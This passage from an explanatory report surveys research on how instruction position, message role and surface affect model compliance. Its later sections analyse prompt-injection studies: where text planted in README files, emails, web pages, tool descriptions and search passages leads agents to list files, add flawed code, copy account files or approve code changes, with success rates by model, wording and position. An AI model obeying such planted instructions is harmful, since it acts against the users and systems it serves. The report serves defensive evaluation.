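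The model matters, since GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the same sources in the same orders and only one of them favored the first. But the set-up seems to matter at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier model from the same family, almost always gave its first citation to the first of two near-identical reviews. A low position hurts a page less if it says something the others don't than if it repeats what the model has already read.

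## How the place of an instruction affects whether it is followed

If a model doesn't cite one page, it can often use another instead, but nothing else in the context replaces an instruction it ignores, such as a rule to reply in French or to leave a file alone.

Moving an instruction can change its order relative to the rest of the text, the role of the message that contains it, and its distance from the words the model is writing. Experimenters rarely change just one of these, which helps explain why some found that moving an instruction made no difference and others found that it more than tripled accuracy.

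### Order, role and distance

Order and role usually go together, since the system prompt comes first and has the most authority. Coming first also puts it farthest from the answer. In the pool assistant, the question, the search results and the closure calendar all come between the system prompt's rule to cite documents and the answer.

As the model writes, an instruction keeps its position in the context, but its distance from the token being generated grows. If a rule is at token 500 and the answer begins at token 3,500, the rule is 3,000 tokens away at first and 13,000 tokens away after 10,000 tokens of output.

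Special tokens mark each message's role, but the model still has to learn which role to obey. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes how Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize system messages over user messages. This kind of training uses conversations with conflicting messages. For example, if the system message requires answers only in English and the user asks for French, the training rewards an answer in English. When the messages don't conflict, the model should follow both.

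The system prompt nearly always comes first, so a model could learn to favor text marked "system", text at the start, or both. Ordinary use can't show which it has learned. Cues of social rank can also override formal roles such as "system", according to an analysis of 120,000 prompts cited by Shin.

### Five places in a configuration file

At the start of each session, coding agents read a configuration file of the project's standing rules. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code to test whether the layout of this file matters. The tested rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions.

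In the main test of position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with a 250-line file, and McMillan moved the rule through five places:

| Line of the file | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant, and a separate test for a U shape found no sign of one. Neither lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, with the rule at the top, nor adding a second file that banned comments inside functions had a detectable effect. A Bayesian analysis favored "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the conflicting file, but it gave no such support for position.

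The position results don't seem to rule out effects above about 6 percentage points, though McMillan says they do. The gap between the first and last lines was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5.9, so the interval runs from roughly 0 to 12 points. This gap was also the largest of ten comparisons, so it is probably an overestimate. A modest advantage for the top of the file remains possible.

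The coding task and the choice of model mattered more than the instruction's position. Compliance ranged from 45.1 to 84.4 percent across five coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.8 points below Sonnet 4.6 with the same file.

All five places were also near the start of the context, before the agent had read any code or written anything. Moving the rule from line 2 to line 250 probably shifted it by a few thousand tokens at most. The experiment therefore tests order within a short block of rules and gives little evidence about what happens when the whole block is far back in the context.

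### Ten instructions in a list

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also tested whether models follow instructions in the middle of a list less often. They attached ten instructions, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, to each of 538 requests and shuffled their order. A program checked whether the answers complied. Across five open models, they found no consistent relation between an instruction's place in the list and compliance. The models generally followed instructions in the middle at least as often as the first or last.

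Compliance fell as the lists of instructions grew. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88 percent of instructions when it had two and 66 percent when it had ten. Elder and colleagues attribute part of this drop to conflicts between the instructions. For example, a model can write at least 300 words or avoid repeating a word, but doing both at once is hard.

To measure conflict, researchers gave a model each pair of instructions separately and counted how often it broke at least one. A list's conflict score is the total of these counts for all its pairs, divided by the number of instructions in the list. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, and lists with higher scores had lower compliance.

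Nearly all of that rise comes from having more pairs, because the score per pair barely changed. Each instruction in a list of ten belongs to nine pairs, and 2.03 ÷ 9 is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for a single pair. The score also counts every failure, so a difficult instruction raises it even if that instruction conflicts with no others.

Individual models can have position effects even when there is "no consistent relation" across models. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews an experiment in which models had to write a text containing a list of required words. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more often included words from early in the list, while two smaller Llama models more often included later ones. Combining the results from such models would hide both patterns. Elder and colleagues don't report compliance rates by position, so readers can't tell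 whether this happened in their study.

Ten short instructions may also be too few to show an effect of position. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. With few words, they missed early and late ones about equally often. With 150 to 200, they missed late ones noticeably more often, and at the highest numbers they again missed both about equally often.

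### The same rule in different messages

Shin tested whether a model would follow a rule to check a set of files by opening each one individually, although it had a tool for checking them all at once. Across 192 sessions, Shin put the rule in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's description, or repeated it. Compliance, measured as the share of files the model opened individually, was 26 percent when the rule was in the tool description and 65 percent when it was repeated.

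Order probably does not explain the low figure, because programs often put tool descriptions near the start of the text, beside the system prompt, where a primacy effect would help. More likely, models learn to treat these descriptions as information about a tool, not as rules for the whole task. The paper does not give separate rates for the system prompt and the user's message, so it does not show whether the system role helped.

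According to Shin, an instruction's position explained 8.9 percent of the variance in compliance, and its content explained 35.8 percent. The ratio depends heavily on which versions an experimenter compares. Shin's wordings included a plain "check these files", which produced no compliance in any of six models, and an explicit ban on batch reading, which produced 100 percent compliance in Claude Sonnet 4 and none in GPT-4o. If the wordings had been more similar to each other, content would probably have looked less important.

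The paper also gives the 35.8 percent figure for an earlier experiment that varied the wording but never moved the rule. So the two percentages may come from different sessions, which would make the "four times" comparison unreliable.

The available tools had a larger effect than position. When Shin removed the batch tool in another experiment, compliance rose from 0 to 74.7 percent. Compliance also depended on what the rule asked for. Models followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision 97 percent of the time, but followed one to mask personal data before analyzing it only 4 percent of the time.

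In a study that Kutomanov summarizes, Eliav compared the system prompt and the user's message more directly by placing lists of 10 to 160 rules in one or the other. The place that worked better differed among the five models tested. With 80 rules, almost no answer followed every rule in either place.

This is consistent with training models to rank system messages above user messages, because the ranking determines which message a model should follow when the two conflict. If nothing in the conversation contradicts a rule, giving it a higher rank may do little to make the model follow it.

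### As the answer grows

McMillan's largest effect appeared within sessions. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would include the comment fell by 5.6 percent on average. If compliance starts at 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1), it falls to 69 percent after ten functions (4 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.25 to 1) and to 56 percent after twenty.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by 16.9 percent with each function, a rate that would lower compliance from 80 to 39 percent over ten functions. When it added a login system, the odds did not decline overall. McMillan noticed this pattern while analyzing the data and had not planned to test for it, so a new experiment is needed to check it.

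Distance alone cannot explain the pattern. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files, which define reusable parts of a page, fell from 98 percent among the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth onward. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout, although later functions in those files were also farther from the rule.

The omissions also began early. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still complied 55 percent of the time afterward. The agent may be imitating its own earlier code, though McMillan did not test this. Once it has written a function without the comment, its most recent example breaks the rule.

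Kutomanov used much simpler instructions to study the effect of a growing answer. GPT-4o mini received a meaningless sequence of one-syllable nouns and a list of replacement rules such as "lake -> stone". It had to copy the sequence while applying every rule. The rules didn't conflict, and a program could check each replacement and identify its position in the answer and its rule's position in the list. The experiment covered 2,958 requests and 642,430 checks.

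Accuracy fell with every kind of load Kutomanov tested, including longer texts, later places in the answer and more rules. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

The layout of the prompt makes the distances easy to work out. The rules come first, then a text of N words, then the answer. When the model writes word k of the answer:

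- distance to the word it is copying ≈ N
- distance to the rules ≈ N + k

With a 1,000-word text, the rules go from about 1,000 to 2,000 words back as the model writes its answer, while the next word to copy stays about 1,000 words back. So a decline over the course of the answer can't be caused by the source text getting farther away.

The decline in compliance can still come from something other than distance from the rules. If the model loses its place in the text, the program counts every replacement it can't match as a failure, which makes late positions look worse. Kutomanov separately analyzes how often and where these collapses occur. The results also come from one small, fairly old model. They are good evidence that applying a rule gets harder in a long answer, but they don't show how fast compliance would decline in a current model doing ordinary work.

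### Repeating the task after long material

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked models graduate-level science questions after long runs of other questions and answers. They stated the task, including the required answer format, either only at the very top or both there and just before the final question. These are the accuracies in percent when the earlier questions came from fields such as history and law and the whole input was about 64,000 tokens long:

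| Model | No earlier questions | Task at top only | Task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 20.5 | 41.6 |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Three models scored below that when the task appeared only at the top, which suggests that wrong choices alone did not explain their scores. Hankache and colleagues read the responses and found that the main problem was formatting. The models often picked the right option but wrote it in a form the scoring program could not read, even though every earlier answer in the conversation used the required format.

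Repeating the task adds a second copy of the instructions and also puts that copy next to the question, so the comparison doesn't show which change helps. In another part of the study, the earlier material was casual chat and the task appeared only once, at the end. At the same length, every model scored within about 5 points of its result in the "repeated" column. This suggests that most of the gain comes from having the instructions near the question, though the comparison is loose because the earlier material was different.

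Kutomanov's review describes two similar results. In conversations of up to 20 turns with accumulating requirements, restating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points. In a study that combined formatting rules with other tasks, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90 to 100 percent.

### Distance from the text an instruction applies to

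An instruction can also be far from the material it concerns. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and had models choose the right sentence for each blank. The instructions and answer options normally came after the report, but they also tried placing them after its opening part and in the middle, without moving the blanks.

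Models filled in blanks more accurately when the instructions were nearby, so moving the instructions earlier raised accuracy in one part of the report and lowered it in another. When the instructions came at the end, models also left blanks near the beginning unfilled more often than later ones.

The block that moved contained the answer options as well as the instructions, so part of the effect may come from having the options close to the blank. The task was also very hard; the 12 models in the main test averaged 21 percent accuracy. Still, the result shows that "put the instructions last" is incomplete advice for a task that involves many parts of a long document.

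### Why the results conflict

The null results and the large effects mostly come from different kinds of change. McMillan and Elder and colleagues moved one rule around within a short block of rules, while Hankache and colleagues added a second copy of the task, separated from the first by thousands of tokens of unrelated material. A model could easily be insensitive to the order of rules within a block and still fail to follow the whole block later in the context.

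Distance doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, though. In Hankache and colleagues' study, inputs of only 4,000 tokens, mostly questions from other fields, cut Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 41.2 to 24.9 percent with the task at the top. McMillan's 500-line file could well be that long, yet it did no detectable harm.

The kind of text in between also seems to matter. When it was 4,000 tokens of science questions instead, Claude Sonnet scored 37.5 percent, 12.6 points higher than with the other text at the same distance. The extra lines in McMillan's file were more project rules and notes, which may interfere less than a conversation about other subjects.

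The models and measures also differ. McMillan used much newer Claude models and checked whether each function had one simple comment. Hankache and colleagues required both the answer and its format to be correct, so a single formatting mistake made a right answer count as wrong.

The role of the message is the least settled of the three factors. None of these experiments placed the same rule both early and late, in both system and user messages, with and without another message contradicting it. If a role's rank matters only when messages conflict, models should follow the rule equally often in either role at the same position when nothing contradicts it. If models have instead learned to favor whatever comes first, they should follow the rule more often in an early user message than in a late system message.

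## Where planted instructions are obeyed most

Developers want a model to follow the system prompt's rules wherever they appear, but never to follow instructions that an outsider plants in a web page or file. Researchers have begun to measure where planted instructions succeed by varying the *surface*, which is the kind of place an agent reads text from (a README file, an email, a web page), and the position within it. In the pool assistant, an outsider could add a line about a private gym to the ticket-price page or to an entry in the closure calendar, at the top or the bottom of either. The surface usually matters more than the position, and the choice of model can matter more than both.

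### One planted text, 36 surfaces

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of placement in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built 30 long tasks in three settings. In the coding setting, an agent works through several programming jobs in one project. In the tool-use setting, it handles someone's banking, travel, messages and files. In the workflow setting, it moves between four workplace applications. The tasks exposed agents to 36 surfaces, and the researchers tried 24 harmful requests, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

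To isolate placement, they kept the planted text identical and moved it between surfaces, and between the start, middle and end of each surface. A script then checked whether the harmful action had happened. They counted success only when the agent had read the text:

success rate = runs in which the agent did what the text asked ÷ runs in which it read the text

Without this condition, a file that agents never open would look safe. Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in under 5 percent of its runs, compared with 77 to 88 percent for code and data files. The overall risk is the share of runs in which an agent opens the file, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it obeys the planted text. If an agent opens a file in 5 percent of runs and obeys the text in 80 percent of those, the attack succeeds in 4 percent of all runs. If it opens another file in 80 percent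 of runs and obeys in 10 percent of those, the attack succeeds in 8 percent.

### Documentation, code and data

These are GPT-5.4's success rates in the coding setting, in percent:

| What the planted text asked for | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file in the project | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add a database function with a known security flaw | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
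| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a discriminatory scholarship function | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Turn a common command into a destructive one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the system's account file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch a risky web page and obey it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions planted in the two documentation files 2.6 times as often as those in code or data files. Nearly all of this difference comes from the first two requests. The request for the discriminatory function succeeded most often from a code file, and the last two requests failed everywhere. A README therefore makes some requests much more likely to succeed, but not all of them.

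Guo and colleagues call this pattern the *trust region effect*. They inferred trust from the agent's behavior and did not examine the model's internals. One plausible explanation is that README and TODO files normally contain instructions, while data files don't. The set-up may also have contributed. The user told the agent to look through the project's documentation first, which could have given those files some of the user's authority. Both documentation files were also at the top of the project, while the code and data files were in subfolders.

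Other agents are vulnerable in different places. In the tool-use setting, GPT-4o was most susceptible to instructions planted in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was more susceptible to those in shared documents and calendar entries. A developer can't assume that a list of one model's vulnerable places applies to another.

GPT-5.4 obeyed planted text more often when the researchers put it at the end of the user's own prompt or in a tool's description than when they put it in any file. In both places, it carried out each of the first four requests in at least 97 percent of runs. Shin found that models followed a rule in a tool description only 26 percent of the time, but that rule required the model to give up a convenient tool, while the requests to GPT-5.4 asked for an additional action. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes how to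 compare such places cleanly, by putting the same text either in a tool's description or in the data the tool returns. If experimenters wrote a different attack for each place, they couldn't separate the effect of the place from that of the wording.

### Text that fits the task

An agent may also be more likely to obey text where it expects to find an answer. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to use a copy of LinkedIn to find out whether a job candidate was allowed to work in the European Union. They planted text on the site to make the agent click through to another website. Three open models clicked through in 52 percent of runs when the text was in the candidate's "About" section, 29 percent when it was in a recommendation, and 4 percent when it was in a random post in the main feed.

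When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the success rate rose to 59 percent for instructions planted there and fell to 20 percent for those planted in the recommendation. These rates include runs in which the agent never read the planted text. Missed text probably doesn't explain the low rate for the random post, because the agent had to go through the main feed to reach the profile.

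The user's request can matter as much as the surface where an instruction is planted. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on an inbox containing a planted instruction. The model tried to carry out the instruction in 96.7 percent of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7 percent when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that is already writing and sending messages may treat sending one more as part of the task.

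### Start, middle and end

Two other studies moved planted text within a single document. In the position test of *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was given long documents to judge or summarize. (LongPiBench, which Tian and colleagues used to study fact-finding, is a different test.) *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tested positions in README files, using both plain text and text formatted like a chat message. The table shows success rates in percent. As in Guo and colleagues' study, the README rates count only runs in which the agent reached the text.

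| Test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tool use | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4, workflow | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resume screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| README, plain text | 8 | 4 | 2 |
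| README, imitation of a message | 6 | 7 | 20 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that planted instructions are consistently more effective at the end of a surface. The evidence is fairly good for GPT-4o, but in the coding setting, instructions at the end did only 0.4 points better than those at the start, which is too little to matter. The workflow rate was more than twice as high at the end as at the start, but both rates are low and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

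The largest effect is in Llama's code reviews, where the text was planted to get a code change approved. Llama approved 53 percent of the changes with the text at the start and 87 percent with it at the end, compared with 13 percent when nothing was planted. If the text only matters for the changes Llama would not have approved anyway, it changed the decision in (53 − 13) ÷ 87 = 46 percent of them at the start and (87 − 13) ÷ 87 = 85 percent at the end. With 100 documents per task, the 95 percent intervals for the raw rates are about 43 to 62 percent and 79 to 92 percent, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gaps in email summaries could be.

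Llama obeyed planted instructions less often at the start of the context than in the middle or at the end, where the rates were similar. In Zehle and Aßenmacher's test, the same model also found facts least often at the start of a long prompt. But the positions in *LongPIBench* also differ in content. In resumes, for instance, the "start" is the education section and the "end" is a footnote. Resume screening can't show a position effect because the attack always succeeded.

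The README results show that wording can reverse the effect of position. Plain-text instructions worked best at the start of the file. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* suggests that an agent that reaches an instruction late has already read enough of the file to treat everything in it as documentation. Instructions that imitated a message worked best at the end, perhaps because a real new message would begin there. The test used only ten code repositories, so the difference between 8 and 2 percent is weak evidence, but the rise from 6 to 20 percent is more convincing.

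### First read or last read

An agent usually reads several surfaces in turn, so planted text can come early or late in that order. Guo and colleagues tested whether this matters with one workflow task in which GPT-5.4 had to read four applications. They reworded the request to cover all 24 reading orders and ran the task 1,440 times. The attack success rate was 6.8 percent when the agent read the planted text first, and 3.5, 5.4 and 4.9 percent when it came second, third and fourth. The intervals overlap, so reading order had no clear effect.

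They take this as evidence that the surface matters more than the order, but the evidence from this test is thin. Success ranged from 1.4 percent in Jira to 6.9 percent in Slack, and even the intervals for those two overlap slightly. The coding results are much stronger evidence that surfaces differ.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. Planted instructions succeeded more often when the agent met them at an earlier step. Within a single tool response, though, they succeeded more often in later fields.

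Planted instructions can be dangerous both at an early step and in a late field because an agent acts many times during a task. Whatever the agent has just read is near the end of its context when it chooses its next action, whether at step 2 or step 12, and text in a late field of the response is slightly nearer the end. Text read at an early step is just as close to the next action, and the agent has more of the task left in which to act on it.

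Two simpler explanations could also account for the effect of early steps. To change the step, Mou and colleagues had to plant the text in a different field, so the early fields may have been more trusted. They chose fields that the agent had read in a run without an attack, but their success rate includes any attacked runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. Early fields would then have an advantage because the agent was more likely to reach them.

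Cao and colleagues compared planted instructions that an agent saw on its first screen, such as in the first email in an inbox, with those it saw later. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late instructions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, though attacks on both models had high success rates in both positions. The comparison used only the email and messaging cases, fewer than 70 of the benchmark's 306, so the difference between the models may be partly chance.

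### Planted text in search results

Position also matters when a model ranks search results. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the planted text was meant to make the model choose the passage containing it. An earlier study had suggested that putting such text at the front or back of the passage made no difference.

Yin and colleagues found that planted text generally worked better at the front when the model compared two passages, but often worked better at the back when it chose the best of four. With one kind of planted text, Gemma-3-4B chose the attacked passage from the four 56.0 percent of the time when the text was at the back and 27.0 percent when it was at the front. Both formats had exceptions. With two passages, one attack on Qwen3-32B succeeded 95.4 percent of the time from the back and 57.9 percent from the front.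 With four, another Qwen3 model was more vulnerable to text at the front.

They also measured the damage to complete rankings, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are near the top. Text at the back did more damage in 14 of 15 models. The reported average gap of 0.11 appears to cover only those 14; the average across all 15 is 0.10. Three models lost almost no ranking quality with the text in either position, so the meaningful count is 11 of 12.

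Planted text was still very harmful at the front. With the text there, each of the 12 vulnerable models scored lower on average than a basic keyword search, which scored 0.51. However, the researchers had planted text in every irrelevant passage among the top 100, which they acknowledge an attacker could rarely do.

The two Flan-T5 models, which were among the three that lost almost nothing, obeyed the planted text in at most 7.3 percent of cases. Flan-T5 has an encoder that reads in both directions, and Yin and colleagues suggest that this reduces the bias toward recent text. But it did not remove the position effect, because the few attacks that worked on these models succeeded more often when the planted text was near the end. Flan-T5 may simply be less likely to follow instructions inside a passage.

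### How much the model matters

Guo and colleagues tested eight models with the same planted text. These are the overall success rates in percent:

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
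| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6 |

Replacing Gemini-3.1-Pro with GPT-5.6 in the coding setting lowers the success rate by 66 points, far more than moving the text within a file could. Some of the differences may come from the agent software, since in the coding and workflow settings the Claude models ran on Anthropic's and the others ran on OpenAI's.

The low rates were also measured with only one planted text. GPT-5.4's rate in the tool-use setting was only 0.3 percent, but a different text succeeded against it in a third of 30 test cases, while three standard texts in the same places failed every time. Mou and colleagues found that success rates also varied across six kinds of wording, from 1.2 to 59.1 percent for GPT-5 and from 3.5 to 63.2 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

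GPT-5.6 did much worse in *LongPIBench*. It produced the result the attacker wanted in 61 percent of cases on average when the planted text claimed to come from someone in authority, compared with 8 percent when nothing was planted. The two studies use different tasks, and a model may refuse to delete a file but still give a paper a higher rating, which looks like an ordinary part of reviewing. The message's role may also have contributed, because Liu, Jia and colleagues put the document in the user's message for GPT models, while an agent normally receives files and web pages as tool results. A low attack success rate in an agent test is therefore weak evidence that a model can safely screen resumes or review papers.

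### Ignored, not refused

When a planted instruction fails, the model usually hasn't objected to it. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures in the tool-use setting into three groups:

| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the text | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Refused | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Tried but failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

When GPT-4o read the planted text, it obeyed in 43.6 percent of runs, ignored the text in about 46 percent, tried to obey but failed in about 10 percent, and refused in only about 0.4 percent. GPT-5.4 refused much more often, but it ignored the text twice as often as it refused.

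A likely reason is that the planted request often has nothing to do with the user's task. An agent looking up a hotel can carry on without deciding whether a line about a bank transfer is an attack. This would fit the results for emails and job profiles, where planted text succeeded more often when it was relevant to the agent's task. It would also mean that an ignored instruction is weak evidence of a defense, because the same text might succeed during another task or from another surface.

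A model that ignores a planted instruction may still have recognized it. The researchers counted a case as refused only if the agent explicitly flagged or rejected the request, and a model could notice an attack and continue without mentioning it. Either way, the user gets no warning that someone has tampered with the page.

How often agents recognize an attack also depends on where it appears. In *VPI-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified the attack and declined to act in 64.4 percent of cases on a copy of Booking.com and 66.5 percent on a copy of the BBC's news site. On email, both Claude models did so in fewer than 16 percent of cases. Cao and colleagues think the pop-up used on the news site may have seemed out of place, whereas emails often ask people to do things.

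### Why no position is safe

The sizes of these effects are easiest to compare within the same studies. This table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in percent, when one factor changed:

| What changed | Model and setting | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position within a surface | GPT-5.4, coding | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Surface | GPT-5.4, coding | 6.3 | 26.0 |
| Position within a surface | GPT-4o, tool use | 39.5 | 51.2 |
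| Surface | GPT-4o, tool use | 28.3 | 60.5 |
| Harmful request | GPT-5.4, README file | 0 | 86 |
| Model | Seven models, coding | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Wording | GPT-5, *ToolHazard* | 1.2 | 59.1 |

The surface figures are plain averages over the requests. The comparison favors factors with more options, such as the seven models, over position, which has only three. Even so, surface had a clearly larger effect than position in both settings. Llama's code reviews are the main exception, with a position effect of 34 points.

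Whether surface or wording matters more varies between sets of test cases. Guo and colleagues first moved a planted instruction, without changing its wording, from a random surface to the kind that had been most vulnerable in earlier runs, always placing it at the end. Against GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from 25.6 to 34.7 percent on one set and from 38.8 to 77.1 percent on another. Improving the wording while keeping the surface then raised it to 62.7 and 81.8 percent. Wording had the larger effect in the first set and surface in the second.

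Making sure that untrusted text never comes last wouldn't reliably reduce the risk, because the most dangerous position changes with the model and the wording. Any reduction would also be small compared with the risk that remains. GPT-4o obeyed instructions planted at the start of a surface 39.5 percent of the time, and Llama approved 53 percent of code changes that had the planted text on the first line. Surrounding the planted text with more material doesn't reliably help either. In a paper-review test without defenses, the attack succeeded 92 percent of the time when the model read only the abstract and 98 percent when it read the whole paper.

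Models are also unreliable at predicting where planted instructions will work. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the most effective placement in the tool-use setting, its first choice worked in 42 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for a fixed ranking based on earlier results. Developers will therefore learn more about their own system's weaknesses by testing it than by asking a model to predict them.

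Even a low success rate adds up if an agent reads many planted texts. In GPT-5.4's workflow tasks, the rate was 2.3 percent at the start of a surface and 5.7 percent at the end. If an agent read 30 such texts and each had an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

- at the start: 1 − 0.977³⁰ = 50 percent
- at the end: 1 − 0.943³⁰ = 83 percent

The true figures could be lower, because real attempts aren't fully independent and a model that ignores a text once will often ignore it again. Even so, an attacker who can edit many pages doesn't need to get the planted instructions into the best position in the context window.

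## Where to place trusted and untrusted material

A developer decides where rules, documents and questions go in the context, but outsiders may have written some of the documents. The best place for a piece of text therefore depends on both its purpose and who wrote it.

### Fewer documents

Leaving out weak documents is the simplest change. Distractors can lower accuracy more than a bad position does, as they did for Claude-1.3 in Liu and colleagues' test. Google's *Long context* also advises developers to leave unnecessary tokens out of prompts for the Gemini models.

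Discarding a document risks losing the answer. Suppose a document with the only copy of the answer adds 60 points to accuracy, and a hard distractor lowers it by 6, which is about what Cuconasu and colleagues measured. Keeping a doubtful document then improves accuracy on average if the chance that it has the answer is above 6 ÷ 66, or about 9 percent. Many useless documents do less harm than a hard distractor, so the true threshold is probably lower. It makes sense to cut documents that almost certainly don't help, but not every document below the top two or three.

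### An order fitted to the model

The usual advice is to put the strongest of the remaining documents at the start and end. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this against AttnRank, their method for fitting the order to each model. AttnRank appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

One study found that attention from the words of a question was higher to documents at the start and end of a list than to those in the middle, a pattern it calls the *attention basin*. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". An effect of token order alone should survive that change, so the models seem to recognize the list as a unit and favor its edges. However, the stripped text was also unlike ordinary writing, which could have changed the attention in other ways.

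AttnRank uses this pattern in two stages:

1. Run about 400 sample prompts, each with the same number of documents. In the model's first attention layer, average the attention from the question to each position. This gives one profile per model, which the developer can reuse.
2. For a new question, let the search program rank the documents. Put the top document in the position with the most attention, the second in the position with the next most, and so on.

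AttnRank arranges documents to suit the model's position bias, putting the best ones where the model pays the most attention. Attention calibration instead tries to remove the bias. If five positions receive 9, 5, 4, 6 and 10 units of attention, AttnRank puts the best document fifth, the second-best first, the third-best fourth, the fourth-best second and the weakest third. It measures attention in the first layer because later layers respond more to what the documents contain.

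They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on two sets of questions that require several facts, with five retrieved documents per question. The first two columns give the ten models' average accuracy in percent. The third gives one model's accuracy on a dialogue task, where the method ordered worked examples instead of documents.

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Dialogue |
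|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 | 45.62 |
| Best first | 42.63 | 32.85 | 46.36 |
| Best last | 43.55 | 34.50 | 46.92 |
| Best at both edges | 42.85 | 32.10 | 46.79 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 | 47.20 |

AttnRank scored higher than random order for every model on both question sets, by about 2 points on average. Putting the best document last, which requires no measurement, gave nearly half of that gain on HotpotQA and almost nine-tenths of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Putting the strongest documents at the start and end barely raised scores on one set and lowered them on the other.

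InternLM3-8B did better on both sets with the best document first than with the fitted order, by 1.4 and 1.3 points. The method's first stage uses attention weights, so it can't be used on a closed model, although Yi and colleagues describe it as treating the model as a black box. A developer with a closed model could run a position sweep instead, but when Cuconasu and colleagues ordered five passages that way, the result did not differ significantly from random order. Putting the best document last is therefore a reasonable default for a short list, and a fitted order is worth trying on an open model if a point or two of accuracy matters.

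### Shuffling and voting

Taking the most common answer from several document orders makes a lucky or unlucky order matter less, but it doesn't always raise accuracy.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions five times, with the sources in a different order each time, and its wrong answers to any one question agree. If it is right in all five orders on 60 questions, in three on 20 and in one on 20, a single random order gives 60 + 12 + 4 = 76 correct answers on average, and a majority vote gives 80. If the last two groups instead have 10 and 30 questions, a single order gives 72 on average and the vote gives 70. Voting helps on questions where the model is usually right and position sometimes misleads it, but it guarantees an error where a distractor misleads the model in most orders.

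Testing only two document orders takes less compute and is still a useful check, because a changed answer may reveal a conflict between sources that the model wouldn't have mentioned. Agreement between orders is not evidence that the documents are safe, since a planted instruction is present in every order.

### Where three developers put the question

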